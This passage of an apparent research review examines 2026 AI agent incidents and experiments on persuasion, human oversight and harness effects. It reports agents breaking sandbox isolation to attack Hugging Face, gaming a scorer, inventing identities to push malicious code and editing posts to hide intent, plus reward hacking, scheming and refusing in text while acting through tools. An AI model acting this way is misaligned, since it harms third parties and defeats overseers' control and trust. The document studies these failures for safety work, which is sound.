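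That monitor is part of the model's surroundings, but its performance depended on what the model wrote. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input is not a general solution either. The same monitor caught the internal model's attack only because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing when given only the commands and results. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the internal model's.

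### Outside readings of the Anthropic cases

Outside commentators are similarly divided. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the pattern a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one supplier built all four exercises. It also mentions a separate case in which a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts more weight on the model, which kept pursuing its goal after its reasoning had identified a problem.

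Both descriptions fit the facts. A shared supplier explains why several models had a connection they should not have had, but it cannot explain why one model stopped when it came across a real company's name and another continued.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its account of the most worrying case, but most of the detailed evidence still comes from the company.

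### Internet access granted on purpose

An unintended internet connection does not explain AISI's case, because AISI meant its agents to have access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and AISI wanted conditions close to those of a capable human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

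In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

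On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

Because all the models took part in the same exercise, this case comes closest to a comparison between models with the same access:

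| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The difference is large, but AISI did not design the exercise to measure it. Some later agents found and reused accounts and material left by earlier ones, so the runs were not independent. AISI was also comparing two versions of the challenge, and less capable models may have been unable to do what Mythos 5 did. Still, most runs with open internet access stayed within the scope of the test, which is evidence against an explanation based on access alone.

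The test design also contributed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting people or to limit their internet use to downloads, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

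AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model staying within its limits. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and now requires staff to justify internet access for each exercise. It also said it could not yet tell when the agent was treating its actions as real and when it was treating them as part of a fictional test.

On 23 October Anthropic published its own study of the case, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report. The study confirms the figure of nine runs out of 43 and reports that the actions in those runs affected real people and organisations. This is compatible with AISI's finding of no harm, since an agent can deceive a maintainer and waste their time without getting its code accepted.

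### Gemini and three organisations

Much less is known about Google's case. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, reconstructs it from statements that Google and Irregular gave to Reuters and *The Guardian*. Irregular ran the exercise in May 2026 in an environment that was supposed to be closed but had internet access. Gemini entered protected systems at three real organisations, using credentials it was not authorised to use. In one instance, as with Opus 4.7, the fictional target shared its name with a real company.

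Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, confirmed the intrusions and said that Gemini had taken the websites to be part of the test. According to Google, the model stopped in all three cases. The company reportedly did not disclose the intrusions at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. The news reports appeared in September.

If Google's account is right, Gemini behaved better after entering a real system than Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 did. But it stopped only after getting in, so stopping limited the intrusions without preventing them. Raftari points out that Google has published no technical report and that the model version, the length of the intrusions and the data involved are not public. The claim that Gemini stopped therefore rests on Google's word. Anthropic's view of a model that stopped became less favourable after its staff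 studied the transcript in detail, which shows why the missing logs matter.

### Defeated isolation at OpenAI

OpenAI's case was the largest, and the only one in which agents broke through a barrier meant to stop them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents worked in sandboxes that ran their commands on isolated virtual computers. Many were not permitted to use the internet or communicate with other agents, but they could get software packages through an internal service. The agents reached the internet by finding and combining flaws in software they were allowed to use.

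Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the events of 7 to 13 July. They identified 1,200 agents that had communicated without authorisation, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They later gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

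OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the exercise, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and staff found that agents had taken over an internal service |
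| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents carried out the main attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its own agents to the attack |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the main attack, and people with the authority to stop the run looked into it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan, who judge that known methods would have prevented the incident and admit that they had been too confident companies would use them.

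OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of programming agents, but not in this exercise. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic for a different kind of attack, because OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve how it reviews the records.

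OpenAI also identified four patterns in the models' behaviour that contributed to the incident: finding illegitimate ways to succeed at a task, persisting when it seemed impossible, communicating without permission and taking on other agents' goals. The exercise had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the exercise but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that similar kinds of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them.

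METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those flags. OpenAI adds that its scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to pass, so the attack did not help them.

Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack against it, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

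Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left. Another expressed doubts about attacking a real company, then went ahead after a different agent told it to. With so many agents at work, a general tendency to refuse gives little protection. Suppose each agent had a 99 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would go ahead is:

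1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.999%

Real agents influence one another, so the assumption of independence is false. In this case, some agents talked others out of particular steps. But one agent's discovery could also help hundreds of others, which makes a single failure more harmful than the formula implies.

After the incident, OpenAI isolated the main model's weights (the files that contain its parameters) and paused some of its training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

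OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this exercise. Using ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could make such attacks more than 100 times less frequent. The instructions are text and don't remove any of the model's access, so this change to the model's surroundings works at least partly by changing what the model tends to do.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. The reported damage is far below Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold, so on their scale the incident was a deviation. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control by whether developers can still reliably predict or steer a system. For about a week OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked another company, so it could not steer the attack. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that loss-of-control incidents are now possible.

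### Comparing the cases

The six runs that Anthropic first identified were about 0.004 per cent of the 141,006 it reviewed, while Mythos 5 went outside the scope in 21 per cent of its runs at AISI. Most of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic's total covers every run in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, including exercises with working targets and no open connection. AISI's total covers a single hard challenge in which every agent was online. Neither rate applies to ordinary tasks, such as tidying a spreadsheet.

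The tasks also make the behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary work. A tester who tells a model to break into a system has authorised actions that would normally be a warning sign, and the model has to work out where that authority ends. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It also found that its cybersecurity classifiers would have almost immediately blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, because the prompts described a hacking exercise. This finding is weaker evidence that the classifiers would stop an agent that starts on a harmless job and then exceeds its authority.

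Most of the evidence comes from organisations describing their own failures. A developer may prefer to blame a configuration error, which is easier to fix than a model. Anthropic's September assessment is more credible because it replaced a favourable reading with a less favourable one. OpenAI's account has had the most outside checking, from METR and Redwood Research, which covered only one week in July, and from Hugging Face's separate report. AISI doesn't sell models, but it designed the test that went wrong.

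Google's case and the January incident point mainly to problems in the model's surroundings. Both involved a connection that should not have existed. Google says the model stopped in its case, and the model in the January incident repeatedly tried to give up. The Opus 4.7 case points to problems in both the surroundings and the model, but more in the surroundings. The open connection and the shared name created the confusion, and the model then failed to ask whether it had permission to attack a company it had correctly identified as real.

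The strongest evidence about a model itself comes from Mythos 5, which overstepped its limits in tests run by two organisations, once with a connection left open by accident and once with internet access granted by the testers. Better isolation would have prevented both incidents, but most other models that AISI tested with the same access did not behave this way.

The OpenAI case points to both just as clearly, but for a different reason. OpenAI's agents created their own access, which is the possibility that *g* measured in the earlier calculation, while in the other cases the access already existed, by mistake or on purpose. Staff could have stopped the agents after any of several warnings, so surroundings that included a prompt human response might still have been enough.

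## Experiments in which the only output is text and a person acts on it

The confirmed accidents and the incidents of 2026 all involved software that carried out a model's commands. In the strictest form of the tool-only view, no program executes anything, and a person reads the text and decides what to do. That person can still complete a feedback loop by following the model's advice and reporting the result, or just by replying after the text has changed their mind. Either response becomes the model's next input. Safety then depends on how often readers reject text they should reject, and several recent experiments bear on that.

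### Changing minds and raising money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

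The human side included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and tried again. The figures are points on the 100-point scale:

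| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters.

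The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, so being free to ignore them was little use. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had made things up.

The fourth experiment measured what participants did after the chat, when they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, they raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The model had no means of making a payment, so all the money came from participants who decided to give it. This is a measured example of Yudkowsky's theoretical argument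 that displaying words can be a way of acting through the user.

Giving pennies to a charity is not harmful, and people may be much more careful with larger sums. The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could detect no effect on a new gift. Fading matters less when the reader immediately does something that cannot be undone, such as sending money to a fraudster.

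### Eight weeks of covert argument

Those participants had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and ran the experiment with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to it.

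For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a model that openly argued against their view.

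The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The eight covert weeks moved it by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, and the covert weeks had an effect of 0.034, which was just large enough to detect.

Part of the gap comes from exposure. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. The rest comes from how little the mentions did. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people whom the covert arguments reached, which splits the gap like this:

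0.36 / 0.034 = (0.068 / 0.034) × (0.36 / 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.3

Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the weakness of a passing mention accounts for a factor of about five. Timing probably explains part of the second factor, because people answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas a covert mention could have been weeks old.

Recognising an attempt to persuade gave participants little protection in this experiment. The covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it. But participants found the open conversation far more obviously persuasive than the covert one, and it had about ten times the effect on them.

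The users were better protected when they were occupied with something else. In a side experiment, the researchers paid the same users to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour it. Their opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert weeks, and some of the change remained three weeks later. Readers therefore seem hardest to persuade when the subject is incidental to what they came for. Someone who asks a model for help with a decision lacks that protection, which is the use the tool-only view assumes.

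A determined company might persuade people more effectively than this experiment did, since the experiment used deliberately mild instructions on a single issue. The company would also be easier to catch, because covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, where outside auditors can look for it.

### When the advice is wrong

Political opinions have no answer key, so these experiments cannot show whether people reject advice because it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used reasoning puzzles with definite answers. Participants could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions determined whether it gave the right answer to each puzzle or a confident wrong one. In the first experiment, with 359 people, the error rates were:

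| | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 54.2% |
| AI available and right | 29.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 68.5% |

People consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer about 80 per cent of the time. Having the AI also raised their average confidence to 77 per cent, from 65 per cent without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

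The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the damage. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, and the faulty AI gave that answer, so some people who followed it would have made the same mistake without it. The rise in errors from 54.2 to 68.5 per cent is a fairer measure.

A defender of the tool-only view could also point out that the AI helped more than it hurt. If it is right a fraction *a* of the time, people with access do better than people without it when:

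*a* × 71.0 + (1 − *a*) × 31.5 > 45.8

That holds whenever *a* is above about 36 per cent, and a good model would be right much more often than that. But this is an argument for the model's usefulness. Having a person decide whether to act on the text is meant to add safety when the model is wrong, and in those cases the people with access made more mistakes than the people who had no AI.

### Time, skill and a way to check

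Rejecting bad advice takes effort, and a deadline leaves less time for it. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the AI at least twice, 12.1 per cent of those with the time limit answered correctly despite wrong advice, compared with 20.4 per cent of those without it. Better presentation may not make up for the lost time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study with links to Microsoft Research, tested a redesigned display for reviewing an agent's work. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

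Skill only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and was not a language model, but a trial with ChatGPT had a similar result. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial involved 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI, and those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones.

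Even a reviewer who notices a mistake may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 per cent of the planted errors, large ones more often than small ones. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards.

The clearest improvement comes from information that does not depend on the model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered science and logic questions, then discussed some of them with an assistant that was either consistently right or consistently wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the one that was wrong 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so people had not learned which kind of assistant they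 had.

Feedback has limits too. In the first of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants saw an assistant get four answers in a row wrong. It still persuaded them 61 per cent of the time on a fifth question, which the researchers had picked because the participants were unsure of it. People are most likely to ask a model about things they do not know, and often nobody will tell them the right answer soon afterwards.

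Programmers can check a model's output more easily than most readers because they can run the code and see whether it works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a programming agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that caused a visible failure. They often missed faults that passed the available checks, yet remained highly confident. All of them worked with the agent, so the study cannot show how many faults they would have introduced working alone.

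In an earlier experiment recounted in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. Insecure code usually runs normally, so running it doesn't reveal the problem. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers and found that only 25 per cent thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Almost all respondents recalled accepting code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

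### How much safety the reader adds

Let *r* be the share of harmful outputs that a reader rejects. The harm that gets through is then (1 − *r*) times what it would be if software acted on every output. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, readers rejected about 20 per cent of the wrong answers they saw. In a later one, people who earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right rejected 42 per cent. With feedback, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues resisted the unreliable assistant 79 per cent of the time, but they had committed to their own answers beforehand, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. The tasks differ too much for a meaningful average, but the results show that having a person involved does not by itself determine *r*.

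*r* also depends on the model. A model that argues better, or whose mistakes are harder to see, lowers *r* even if the reader's skill and freedom stay the same. Growing trust can also lower it, as Gwern argued.

The reader's slowness adds a protection that does not rely on judgement. A person carrying out Claude Opus 4.7's roughly 1,800 actions by hand would have needed far longer, and would have had many more chances to stop or to ask whose system it was. Requiring a person to act can therefore prevent harms that depend on speed or on large numbers of actions, and harms that a competent reader can recognise, but it only delays a harmful plan that looks sensible at every stage.

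None of these experiments tested such a plan. The longest ran for eight weeks but consisted of separate remarks on one topic, and the wrong advice in the other studies concerned single questions. Researchers also chose the model's goal each time, so the results show what models can do to readers when told to, but give little evidence of what models tend to do unprompted.

A model that pursued an aim of its own could also try many readers. As in the calculation for OpenAI's agents, refusals protect less as the numbers grow. If ten people each independently had a 79 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would agree is:

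1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 91%

Real people can warn one another, which would lower the figure, but only if they realise they are dealing with the same attempt. The nearest real case is the software maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code during AISI's test, but that was one person, who had the skill to judge the code, and someone else had challenged it in a public discussion.

Readers may also misjudge why a model is wrong. Jones and colleagues asked participants why the unreliable assistant had made so many mistakes. The participants rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them.

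## Experiments that keep the model and change what it is connected to

A harness can run thousands of steps in the time a person needs for a few, and a model that is almost always harmless may still do harm somewhere among them. If each step carries an independent chance *p* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one such action in *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance of a harmful action at each step, is 0.1 per cent. A test of 100 single steps would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. In a job of 1,000 steps, the same model would have a 63 per cent chance of taking at least one harmful action.

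How much a reviewer helps depends on how many actions the reviewer reads and how many of the harmful ones the reviewer then catches:

| Reviewer | Actions read | Harmful actions caught, of those read | Chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 63% |
| Careful, reads everything | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Careful, reads a fifth | 20% | 90% | 56% |
| Inattentive, reads everything | 100% | 13.6% | 58% |

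The last row uses the catch rate of the hired testers in Anthropic's experiment. At that rate, reading every action is slightly less effective than carefully reading a fifth of them.

### Why one mistake leads to another

In practice, each step depends on earlier ones because it starts from the text and files they left behind. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes one form of this dependence, self-conditioning, in which a model goes on to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own. The researchers reviewed failed runs on three agent tests by hand. Failures of roughly this kind made up about 20 per cent of the total on GAIA (research questions), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These are rough estimates because reviewers can often disagree about which step was wrong.

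*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes from failed programming and computer tasks. It concluded that the main danger of a long task is that agents rarely catch and correct their first mistake, which then carries through to the end.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the effect with a simple model in which a run is either clean or carries an uncorrected error. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing permanently. If the agent never notices its errors, about 11 per cent of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 50 per cent chance of recovering from an error at each step, about 77 per cent survive.

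These studies are about failed tasks, most of which hurt nobody, but the clustering of errors matters for harm too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence does not confirm. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, for reasons that researchers cannot yet reliably predict.

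Suppose that one run in 100 derails and takes a harmful action at 10 per cent of its steps, while the other 99 do no harm. The average is still 0.1 per cent per step, but the chance that a 1,000-step job does any harm falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. The derailed run, however, contains about 100 harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of them and blocks each one separately still lets about ten through. If the reviewer instead ends the run at the first one caught, nine out of ten derailed runs do no harm. For failures of this kind, being able to stop a run is much more useful than being able to block single commands.

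### Feedback loops and in-context reward hacking

One step can also affect later steps through its results in the world. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving the intended goal. It is mainly a problem of training, when rewards change a model's parameters. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, which needs no training. The parameters stay fixed, but the results of earlier outputs return to the model as text and change what it writes next. Later surveys, including *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), acknowledge that models can exploit a measure in this way while people are using them.

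Pan and colleagues identified two mechanisms. In the first, *output refinement*, a model keeps improving the same kind of output. The usual example, repeated in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is an agent that tries to increase engagement on social media. The harness publishes a post, returns the number of likes and replies, and prompts the model for another. If angry posts get more replies, the posts can become steadily more toxic, although nobody asked for toxicity.

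In *policy refinement*, the model changes its whole approach in response to an obstacle. One example is the agent at Anthropic that could not upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site.

Pan and colleagues found that harmful side effects increased as the loop went on. A test that grades a single post would miss this, because the first post may be acceptable and the trouble comes from the replies to it. The models in those experiments are long out of date, so the study is best read as the origin of the idea.

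*COBALT* (2026) found related behaviour in programming, where a model revises its code after seeing which tests it fails. The researchers made some of the tests wrong. Even recent models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests, and extra training on examples with faulty feedback removed only some of this behaviour.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on loops in which an optimiser repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompt to get better marks from an automated judge. The optimiser exploited the judge's preference for certain keywords by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of them. This raised the marks without breaking any rules or adding any meaning. In other runs the system read the answer key. Those runs all scored 100 per cent, while runs without cheating scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent. The judge was also unreliable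 to begin with, agreeing with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the small set used to tune it but only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a scenario in which a medical adviser running on Gemini 2.5 Pro is given a memory of which past actions satisfied users and told that success means a satisfaction score of at least 90. A user then writes that he has been shot in the chest. The action that most satisfied past users may not be the one that gets him to a hospital.

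The feedback in all of these loops was either false or measured the wrong thing. Accurate feedback has the opposite effect, as when an agent reads an error message and corrects its command. A feedback loop strengthens whatever it measures, so whoever chooses the measure strongly influences the result, even if the model never changes.

### The same model with a better memory

Loops can also change how capable a model appears. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Its score reflects how efficiently a system plays compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a special adapter. The same model scored 70.3 per cent in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But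 Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives much more detail about an earlier model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort:

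| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With the adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

With the adapter, the model scored almost equally well at every level of reasoning effort. Without it, the level of effort changed the score by up to 45 points, and even the best score was far below the worst score with the adapter. Running the model with the adapter also cost less at every effort level.

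OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also began dropping the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the model's output to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's results with the later model support the same conclusion, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

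The two changes gave the model a better memory, which was enough to turn a mediocre player into an excellent one, although neither change let it affect anything outside the game. A safety test in a basic harness may therefore greatly understate a model's capability. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities in one harness and sells it in a better one could release abilities that it never measured. In the earlier table of weak and strong models, an improved harness can move a company from the weak row to the strong one even if it keeps the same model.

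*ClawsBench* (2026) measured both the success and the safety of office agents in simulated workspaces. Without help, the agents completed 0 to 8 per cent of ordinary tasks, and many runs ended within three steps because the agents lacked basic information about how to operate. In one harness, adding a general standing prompt and "skills" that supplied this information raised success to between 39 and 63 per cent. The skills also increased unsafe actions, but the standing prompt counteracted the increase.

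Some of the unaided agents' apparent safety was just incompetence, because an agent that cannot find the delete command cannot misuse it. The standing prompt shows that a developer can add abilities and caution at the same time, although the caution does not arise on its own.

### The same harmful request in different harnesses

A more direct test of the surroundings' effect is to send a model the same harmful requests with and without a harness. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested four models this way, using harnesses built for scientific research. In the most extreme case, the DrugAgent harness raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 percentage points, to 72 per cent. Another harness, STELLA, left the rate the same or slightly lower for all four models, and a third, CACTUS, raised it only a little.

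The gaps grew under an automated attack that kept rewording a request until it worked. The attack succeeded on 2 per cent of requests to GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38 to 60 per cent when the model ran inside a harness. For the newer GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2 per cent to between 8 and 30 per cent. A company that tested either model alone would have had little warning of the higher rates.

Averages across many tests show less dramatic effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared direct calls to six models with calls through several types of harness, using 60,112 responses and an analysis plan fixed in advance. The rate of safe responses differed between harnesses by far more than chance would explain, but the size of the effect varied widely between benchmarks. None of the harnesses significantly reduced accuracy on a control test of factual recall, so the models had not simply become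 worse at everything.

The effect was smaller still in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested compliance with rules on banking conduct. Averaged over four models, the share of correct decisions ranged only from 87.3 to 92.1 per cent across five harnesses. The choice of harness made no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but Qwen 3.8 Flash Next got 93.6 per cent of cases right when a reviewer checked its work and 82.1 per cent when it had to search for the bank's policy itself. The first result made it the most compliant of the four models, and the second made it the least compliant. With 156 cases for each combination of model and harness, the evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is only suggestive.

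*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for programming agents, found that the choice of harness mattered more for strong models than for weak ones. If that holds generally, what a model is connected to will matter more as models improve.

Small changes to the connections can also have large effects. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of scheming, meaning behaviour such as self-preservation and the pursuit of extra resources. In that study, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59 to 3 per cent. The study also found that adversarial prompts could reliably induce scheming, and that more oversight sometimes increased it, by up to 25 per cent.

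Because the model's parameters are identical in each of these comparisons, they are good evidence that the surroundings can cause a difference in harm. They are weaker evidence about which part of the surroundings is responsible, because a harness combines prompts, tools, memory and checks, and most of these studies replaced the whole harness. Removing one tool helps identify the responsible part more than switching from one commercial harness to another. The results also show that more software doesn't always mean more danger, since STELLA and the banking reviewer did no harm or helped.

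### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a request in conversation would also refuse to carry it out, as people who judge a model by talking to it assume. The researchers gave tools to six leading models, tried to talk them into forbidden actions in areas such as medicine, finance and infrastructure, and recorded both what they wrote and which tools they called. All six sometimes refused an action in their text while requesting it through a tool call.

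This happened 219 times even when the standing instructions emphasised safety. The study produced 17,420 results under three sets of instructions, so if each set accounted for about a third of them, the 219 cases were a little under 4 per cent of the results under safety instructions. At that rate it is uncommon in a single request, but by the repetition formula the chance of at least one case rises quickly over a long job.

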